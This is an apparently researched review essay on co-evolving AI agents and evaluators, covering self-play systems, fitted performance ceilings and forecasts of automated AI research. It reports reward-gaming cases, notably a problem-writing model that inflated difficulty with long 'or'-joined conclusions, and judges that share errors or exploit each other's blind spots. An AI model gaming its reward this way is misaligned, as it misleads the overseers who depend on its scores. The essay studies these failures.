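Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores from a panel of judges cannot, on their own, show whether all the judges are wrong by the same amount. Suppose three judges each give a report 8 out of 10. The report may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three judges may overrate it by 3. The judges give the same scores and agree equally in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires an outside reference or some further assumption about the judges.

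Adding similar judges doesn't help much either. If *J* judges make errors of equal variance with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above two.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *J-Zero*, where one model writes tasks, another solves them, and a judge learns from pairs of answers in which one is assumed to be better because of how it was produced. For example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt. These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so training on them can't simply reinforce the way it already scores answers.

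A 4B model trained this way improved through all ten rounds, while two earlier systems peaked after the second. On open-ended benchmarks it scored 20.8, compared with 16.4 when the judge stayed frozen and 9.6 before training. This is good evidence that a learned judge can stay useful for longer than a fixed one.

But the assumptions were often wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, and in the first round it chose the one assembled from subtasks only 21% of the time. This rose above half in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. The system had another kind of pair to learn from during the early rounds, but the problem became visible only through an outside judge. The system's own judge also started as an existing reward model, so it had learned about answer quality before the loop began.

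In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator inspects the results of an agent's work, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet, instead of trusting the agent's account. The harnesses of both agent and evaluator evolve during a single task, without test scores or labeled examples. On a benchmark of office workflows, this method completed 37.0% of tasks, compared with 33.7% for a version of the Red Queen Gödel Machine without its labeled anchor. A search with access to the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%.

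Inspection gives the evaluator real evidence, but a model still has to interpret it. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing result. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent, the evaluator and the reviewer that compares evaluators may all misread evidence in the same way.

The remedies differ in what they cost and in what they need from outside the loop:

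| Remedy | Main cost | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Task gate | Two runs of each program | Software that can execute the task |
| CrossFit | 72% to 79% more computation | Separate source documents |
| Double Ratchet's anchor | Labeled examples and regular audits | Trusted labels and an independent judge |
| J-Zero's paired answers | Extra answers and judge training | A judge that is already fairly good |
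| Inspecting results | More model calls and tool use | Results that the evaluator can examine |

Search tasks fall between code and essays in how easily answers can be checked. *SearchMaster* (2026) ties each generated question to evidence in a searchable collection, and training on these questions raised a 9B model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 38.2% to 51.5%. The method requires several attempts at every question and calls to a verifier.

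A system can check some parts of a research report in this way, such as whether a cited page supports a claim. Whether the report's question is worthwhile is harder to check, and developers may have to rely on people or a stronger model. A stronger model is an imperfect reference because random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab's correction requires two references with independent errors, ideally references of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. No exact checker exists for the most open-ended parts of a report, so the second reference would probably have to be human readers.

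## Whether the ceiling rises or is only reached sooner

A co-evolving system can avoid shared errors and outperform a system trained against a fixed evaluator, but still only reach the same ceiling sooner, in line with the deflationary view. A single comparison of scores can't show whether a method is faster or has a higher ceiling, so researchers fit a curve to each run and estimate where its scores would level off.

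### A curve with a ceiling

For reinforcement learning, a common choice is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

- *R* is the score after the run has used an amount of compute *C*.
- *R*₀ is the score at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling.
- *C*_mid, the midpoint, is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the score rises around the midpoint.

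In an invented example, the original run starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 50%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1. A second run differs only in its midpoint, which is 500 GPU-hours, and a third only in its ceiling, which is 80%.

| GPU-hours | Original | Earlier midpoint | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
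| 10,000 | 47.3% | 48.6% | 74.5% |
| 100,000 | 49.7% | 49.9% | 79.4% |

At 100 hours, the two variants differ by half a point. On a test of 1,000 problems, each score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so nobody could tell which variant had the higher ceiling. The scores are this close because, when *C* is far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)(*C*/*C*_mid)^*B*. With *B* at 1, halving the midpoint doubles the early gain, and so does doubling the distance from *R*₀ to the ceiling.

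### What raises the ceiling in practice

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) fitted this curve to language models in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained an 8B model on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from training.

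In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run stayed close to that curve for another 50,000. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted a ceiling of 100%. Three repeats of a shorter run gave slightly different ceilings, so Khatri and colleagues allow an error of about 2 points.

Some changes mainly affected speed. For example, letting the model keep writing answers while its weights were being updated got it to about the same ceiling sooner. Other changes affected the ceiling. In one version of the training method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches slowed the early gains but led to higher ceilings, so a developer who stopped early would have picked the wrong settings.

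A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A higher ceiling alone therefore doesn't rule out ordinary scaling. To be credited with the gain, co-evolution has to raise the ceiling while the model and the length of reasoning stay the same.

Whether there appears to be a ceiling at all can depend on which curve is fitted to the scores. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sigmoid with a formula in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, without limit. Over the first 200 training steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable.

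The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both formulas were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the sigmoid to ask whether self-play raises the ceiling. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), proves theorems in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. The researchers removed problems that existing provers solved easily and those that appeared impossible to prove, which left 3,323 target problems.

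The system has three roles, all of which start from the same 7B model. The Solver writes proofs, the Conjecturer writes new problems, and the Guide rates the new problems. Each round works as follows:

1. The Conjecturer reads each unsolved target and writes a simpler problem that might help with it.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
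3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in half of its attempts or fewer.
4. The Conjecturer trains on the reward *R*_synth = *R*_solve × *R*_guide.

*R*_solve rewards problems that are hard but solvable. It equals 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the Solver succeeds, except that it is zero if the Solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

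*R*_guide rewards relevance and clarity. The Guide rates a problem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 0 or 1. The score is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), with a minimum of zero, but any problem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero.

Suppose the Solver proves a new problem in two of eight attempts, so *R*_solve is 0.75. If the Guide gives the problem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, *R*_guide is 6. The reward is then 4.5. The system rescales this to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the rest of the batch.

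Bailey and colleagues measured the share of targets that the Solver had proved at least once. They compared SGS with the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that trained the same model on the targets alone. SGS passed this baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. SGS's own fitted ceiling was 67.1%, which they describe as 7% higher. The baseline's ceiling was therefore about 60% if they mean percentage points, or about 63% if they mean a ratio.

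When the researchers refitted the SGS curve to random halves of its data, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, which is much smaller than the advantage. But all those fits used data from one run, so they don't show how much the ceiling might vary between runs. If the 2-point margin that Khatri and colleagues found applies here, the advantage would still be too large to be due to chance.

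After about 200 rounds, the 7B model had also proved more targets than a 671B model from the same family. The comparison favors the 7B model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each target, while the 671B model made four.

The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in 4 million attempts. SGS proved almost 10% of these, or roughly 130 theorems, but only after 8 million attempts. The baseline's score on this group is zero by definition, and a longer or repeated baseline run would probably have proved some of them.

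The main limitation is that Bailey and colleagues measured SGS on the same targets it trained on. The result shows that self-play can solve more of a fixed list of problems, which is useful in mathematics, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones.

### Which parts of the system mattered

Bailey and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system missing:

| Version | Result |
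|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer frozen | Worse than without the Guide, better than the baseline |
| No targets shown to the Conjecturer, no Guide | No better than the baseline |

The best evidence for co-evolution comes from the version with a frozen Conjecturer. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that Conjecturer could write, which left fewer and fewer to learn from. The version with no Guide did better, and it differs from the frozen version only in that its Conjecturer keeps learning.

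When the Conjecturer wasn't shown the targets, it still generated many difficult problems, but training on them didn't improve results on the targets.

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to make problems difficult without making them useful, by writing long conclusions that joined many statements with "or". Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the targets.

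However, removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 points. If each fit has an error of about 1.1 points, this drop is roughly one standard deviation of the difference between the two fits. The full system was ahead throughout training, so the Guide probably helped, but its effect on the ceiling is uncertain.

Neither the Guide nor the Lean checker changed during training, so SGS tests co-evolving tasks and provides no direct evidence about a co-evolving judge. Bailey and colleagues had, however, improved the Guide beforehand by doing a long trial run, looking for flaws in the problems it produced, and instructing the Guide to penalize those flaws. Developers already do this kind of manual repair. The researchers expect that the Guide will also have to learn for the system to solve the hardest problems.

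Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also kept the judge fixed in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. Their model writes and solves planning problems, such as how to schedule deliveries at the lowest cost, and standard optimization software checks the answers. With no prepared training data, it matched leading methods that used 10,000 to 200,000 examples. This saves a lot of human work, but matching those methods doesn't show a higher ceiling.

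### Earlier systems that stopped improving

Earlier proposer-and-solver systems often improved quickly and then stopped. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained one copy of a model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them, using the solver's majority vote as the answer key. The proposer earned the most for questions on which half of the solver's answers agreed with the majority. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of model:

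| Training steps | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 15 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 30 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 45 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 60 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

Each model made most of its gain in the first 15 steps. The larger models kept their gains longer, but all three ended below their peaks. A rising sigmoid can level off but never fall, so one fitted to the 4B model's first 45 steps could not have predicted the decline.

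A majority vote can reward wrong answers, which might explain the decline in R-Zero. But the system described in *Absolute Zero* (2025) checks its answers by running code, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that both systems often plateau quickly and can even get worse. An accurate checker can verify the solver's answers, but it doesn't give the proposer new ideas for questions.

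Yu and colleagues found that the variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by how many different word pairs they contained, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The measure then recovered, but mainly because the questions had become much longer.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues showed the proposer a few human-written examples and mixed others like them into the solver's training. They used 1% to 5% of a set of 232,000 examples. With 5%, an 8B model averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the full set. They say that this delays the plateau, but don't claim that it removes it.

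Other systems show a similar mix of plateaus and continued gains. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which introduced the search agents discussed earlier, a 7B model's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360 after the second round, and further rounds added little for either size of model. *MM-Zero* (2026), by contrast, reports that a system that answers questions about images was still improving in its fifth round.

*RemoteZero* (2026) tested whether too little data can cause a plateau. Its model, which answers questions about locations in satellite images, had nearly stopped improving by the sixth round on a fixed pool of questions. When the researchers doubled the accumulated data at each stage, the gains continued. In this case the amount of data seems to have set the limit, and ordinary scaling was enough to raise it.

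### When the answers become too similar

The solver's answers can also become less varied. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy fell sharply as 3B and 7B models trained with the Absolute Zero method. In the 3B model, entropy stayed higher when the proposer was frozen, perhaps because training then updated the shared weights for only one role.

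Low entropy can stop co-evolution from working. Bailey and colleagues trained their Solver with CISPO, a method that had raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. The Solver's entropy collapsed, and it began to solve each problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO with no Conjecturer.

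The 7% advantage is harder to generalize because it came from a particular combination of Solver training and problem writing, and one change to the Solver's training eliminated it.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has. They usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

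Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 40% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average score on a single attempt is 20.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve every one. After training, it solves the first half 90% of the time and never solves the second half. Its single-attempt score has more than doubled to 45%, while its score with 1,024 attempts has fallen to 50%.

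Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, and it suggested that training mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. The ProRL project reached a different conclusion the same year. According to Khatri and colleagues, 16,000 GPU-hours of training led a 1.5B-parameter model to find solution strategies beyond those of the original.

Chae and colleagues found that the self-play models they tested did better than the original models with few attempts and worse with many, although the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant. They also argue formally that self-play can't produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability.

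Even if training only makes outputs that were already possible more likely, that limit probably matters less than it seems. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of a hard theorem. If training raises the chance of finding that proof from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, the ability is new for anyone using the model.

Results from 2026 suggest that training raises the ceiling on some tasks and only helps models reach it sooner on others. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14B model on mathematics and found that it usually did better than the original model when given one attempt but worse when given 1,024, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On a set of programming problems, adding code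 to the training data reversed the direction of the change at 1,024 attempts.

The original and trained models each answered 240 questions 16 times. The trained model used fewer methods per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the original's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for instance, the original always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a faster search.

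These methods may not have been new to the model. If the original model used a method in 2% of its answers, there would be a 72% chance that none of 16 sampled answers used it. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing methods can either raise or lower its score when it gets many attempts, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model has learned a new method.

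SGS is relevant here because its measure counts a theorem as proved if any of more than a thousand attempts succeeds. It outperformed both repeated sampling without training and ordinary reinforcement learning, so its self-made problems extended what the model could prove with a realistic amount of compute. Finding out whether the extra proofs used new techniques would require comparing the proofs themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did with their models' answers.

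## Whether the gains would speed up AI progress as a whole

If co-evolution makes agents better at proofs or bug fixes, it could also help to build the next generation of AI. The effect on the pace of progress could take three forms:

- A *one-time gain* makes today's agents better but doesn't change how fast they improve afterward.
- A *faster steady rate* shortens every later step by the same proportion.
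- With *acceleration*, each gain makes the next one come sooner.

### A simple growth model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, and suppose that it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*φ*.

The constant *k* sets the overall speed, and the power *φ* determines how much the current level of AI contributes to further progress. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*φ*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take:

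| Power | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *φ* = 0.5 | 17 months | 24 | 34 | 48 | 135 months |
| *φ* = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| *φ* = 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow the process before then.

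With *φ* at 1, a one-time gain that raises *A* by 50% puts progress seven months ahead of schedule and keeps it there. A faster steady rate means a higher *k*. In the earlier example, where automated test-writing cut each round of development from ten weeks to six, *k* rises by 67% and the doubling time falls from 12 months to about seven. Acceleration requires *φ* to be greater than 1.

Co-evolution could raise *φ* as well as *k*, because the judge would improve with the agent instead of only as fast as its maintainers could improve it. Suppose the rate of progress depends on the agent's quality to the power 0.6 and the judge's to the power 0.3. With a fixed judge, *φ* is 0.6, and each doubling of the agent's quality takes 32% longer than the last. If the judge improves in proportion to the agent, *φ* rises to 0.9, and each doubling takes 7% longer. An agent and a judge can therefore keep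 improving each other indefinitely without the doublings getting any faster.

### What estimates of research returns imply

Economists have tried to estimate whether AI research as a whole is above or below this threshold. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered what would happen if AI could do all AI research and development (R&D). They compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows, and concluded that the feedback would probably be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

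Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard equation for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

*R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research, and the amount it can do grows as *A*^*η*, then *φ* = 1 + *λη* − *β*. Economists usually report the returns to research, *r* = *λη*/*β*, which is greater than 1 exactly when *φ* is.

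In this model, each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*r*−1). Published estimates of *r* therefore have very different implications:

| Estimate | *r* | Change in growth rate per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 0.45 | −32% |
| Tadepalli, central | 1.07 | +5% |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest of three fields | 1.2 | +15% |
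| Ho and Whitfill, highest of three fields | 1.9 | +87% |
| Tadepalli, high end | 2.52 | +187% |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite the Ho and Whitfill estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Their co-authors include Clune and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

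Tadepalli's estimates in the table are for efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it has already automated. He separately estimates returns for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1, because the lower one determines the rate of progress in the long run. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80%.

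Co-evolution's main promise is to help AI do work that currently lacks a good evaluator. That would mostly raise capability, which is probably not the bottleneck if Tadepalli is right. Co-evolution would help more with efficiency if it let small models do the work of large ones. The 7B theorem prover trained by self-play is a hint that this is possible, although it had hundreds of times as many attempts as the 671B model it overtook.

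Chan and colleagues also discuss a shortage of data as a possible limit. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has depended on fast, checkable feedback, and they say a key question is how widely that approach generalizes. Good co-evolving evaluators would help with this, but they might worsen another limit Chan and colleagues discuss, the supply of computing power for experiments. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evaluation already uses almost all the computation.

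### What experiments show about acceleration

No co-evolution experiment has run long enough to estimate *φ*. Lee and colleagues' two-cycle experiment, in which one model ran and compared its own research, comes closest to showing signs of acceleration. On the Elo scale used for games, the model's win rates against the original model equal a gain of 27 points in the first cycle and another 119 in the second.

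However, two cycles are too few to establish a trend, and R-Zero showed the opposite pattern, where most of its improvement came in the first 15 training steps.

The broader literature has the same gap. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Hao Wu and colleagues, found no study that establishes reliably accelerating improvement. The survey lists feedback quality among the central constraints, which gives some support to working on evaluators. Another constraint it lists is independent validation, which most co-evolution experiments lack.

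### How fast AI is improving now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

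The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

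A constant doubling time, however short, matches the middle row of the growth table, where progress is fast but steady. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence of a change in pace. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times and that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

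METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute and software each contribute a threefold improvement per year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Progress at twice that pace would be 81-fold per year. If compute still contributes only a factor of three, software must contribute a factor of 27, which is three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale.

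Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes about nine times as much labor. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, because easier discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, but such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

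Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% in March. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which are in the same family as the agent they rate.

The share of work Claude does also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly, and people did the rest as before, research would go only 35% faster. Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the effect could be larger. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

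### What forecasters expect

Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that "there's a likely chance (60%+) that no-human-involved AI R&D" happens "by the end of 2028". By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor without help. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas but may not need to, because most AI research consists of scaling things up and fixing what breaks.

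The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. On November 10, they wrote that such a researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027" if nobody deliberately slows development. They estimate that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model.

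Other forecasts concern different milestones. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can automate AI R&D projects that last months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI R&D with no human involvement | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
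| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI R&D projects lasting months | By mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

None of these forecasts mentions co-evolution or self-play, so they are not predictions that co-evolution will work. Clark comes closest, commenting on *Digital Red Queen* that this kind of competition should improve AI more broadly, but without giving a date or probability.

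In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats when AI will automate its own research and whether progress will then keep accelerating as separate questions. He thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating, which he says "still could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

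### Why co-evolution can't yet take the credit

Leading companies increase compute, data and staff while also improving their harnesses and training methods. A faster trend reflects all of these changes, and companies publish too little to separate their effects.

Even complete records might not settle how much credit each change deserves, because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Suppose extra reinforcement learning alone raises an agent's score by 4 points, a co-evolving evaluator alone raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 10. A developer who adds the evaluator first will credit it with 1 point, while one who adds it after the extra reinforcement learning will credit it with 6. Both figures are correct for the order in which the changes were made.

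The timing doesn't suggest co-evolution either. By Clark's figures, the time horizon of leading models grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024, before researchers published most of the co-training systems described here. Companies may have used similar methods privately, but the trend isn't evidence that they did.

The pattern across subjects may be a better clue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, with the effect concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields with reinforcement learning, and software can check many of the answers. Davidson also attributes part of the recent speedup to reinforcement learning.

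This suggests that good evaluators help a great deal, but not that they have to improve along with the agents. Still, if progress has been fastest where evaluators are best, a method that produced good evaluators for other subjects could be very valuable.

AI's growing role in research makes it even harder to tell what caused the progress. When Claude writes a new test suite for its successor, the result could count as automated labor, a better evaluator or a step in co-evolution. If a company reports only the share of work done by AI, readers can't tell which part of that work produced the gains.

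### The case for slower effects

Nathan Lambert's argument in Interconnects about friction applies well to a company with thousands of AI researchers. He uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when only part of it can run in parallel. If 90% of a project can be split among workers, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one and 100 finish 9.2 times as fast, but no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast.

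Lambert notes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar solutions. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

A reliable automated judge would relax this limit by picking out the best of 300 agents' work. But current models seem poor at building such judges for open-ended research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't rule out co-evolution, because designing an evaluation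 from scratch is harder than improving an existing reviewer against labeled examples. But they suggest people will have to supply the starting point for a while.

AI agents are also weak at discovering new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to find a technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The human technique trains a model on feedback from its own mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

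Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument about organizations applies to the adoption of AI, which comes after the research. Even if a laboratory's models improved ten times as fast, hospitals and courts would still need time to test them, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. That would slow the effects on society without necessarily slowing the research. Their observation about open-ended tasks is more relevant to the research, since the choice of a research direction is hard to score.

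A shortage of compute could slow research more directly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research as a combination of thinking and experiments, so the outcome depends on how well one can replace the other. Davidson argues that the recent doubling of pace already rules out the strictest version of this limit, because the growth of AI labor sped up and the growth of compute did not. He still finds it plausible that a lack of compute will slow progress later.

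### The forecasting record

However, recent progress has surprised even some forecasters who already expected it to be fast. Lifland and colleagues called the speedup that METR attributed to AI "very unexpected". Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realized.

Benchmark scores have risen quickly too. According to Clark, the best score on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, was about 2% when it launched in late 2023. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 93.9%, which effectively saturates the benchmark.

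Some detailed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they revised this to about 75% in July. But by November, their project judged that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario.

This mixed record gives some reason to doubt confident predictions of slow progress. It is weaker evidence for acceleration, because a forecast can be far too low if it underestimates a steady rate. In the growth model, someone who expects a doubling every 12 months when the true time is six will be too low by a factor of eight after three years, even with *φ* equal to 1 throughout. Software can check the answers on SWE-bench, so the rise in scores there is also little guide to the open-ended work for which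 co-evolving evaluators would matter most.

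## Tests that would tell co-evolution from ordinary scaling

A controlled experiment could show how much co-evolving evaluators contribute, which overall trends can't because companies change many things at once. Most studies compare co-evolution with a single alternative, usually a fixed evaluator, so any difference they find has several possible explanations. Ruling these out takes at least four arms (versions of the experiment) that start from the same agent and use the same total compute.

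### Four arms

- *Fixed evaluator.* One evaluator scores the agent's work from start to finish.
- *Scheduled evaluator.* The evaluator changes at preset times, however the agent is doing.
- *Co-evolving evaluator.* The evaluator changes in response to the agent's work.
- *Extra compute.* The evaluator stays fixed, and the compute that co-evolution would have spent on evaluators goes to longer reasoning or more attempts.

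The fixed evaluator should be the best one available, because almost any alternative looks good compared with a poor one, such as the judge in the paper-writing experiment, which rejected nearly every paper.

Researchers could build the scheduled arm by recording the evaluators from one co-evolving search and replaying them to a new agent, in the same order and at the same points. These evaluators would have developed in response to a different agent's mistakes. If the new agent did just as well as a co-evolving agent, the benefit would come from changing the evaluator, and the changes wouldn't need to depend on the agent being trained. The sorting-network and phage experiments lacked this control.

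Task order can affect results even when nobody planned it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied web-browsing agents that write themselves notes after each task. In a benchmark's default order, where easier tasks came first, one method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which was within the noise. When they shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered it by 4.5 points. All four arms should therefore use the same task order, and repeated searches should use different orders.

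The robot experiment in the Red Queen study tested the scheduled arm, because Iacob and colleagues added an obstacle at the 20th evaluation and a wider one at the 50th, regardless of how well the robots were walking.

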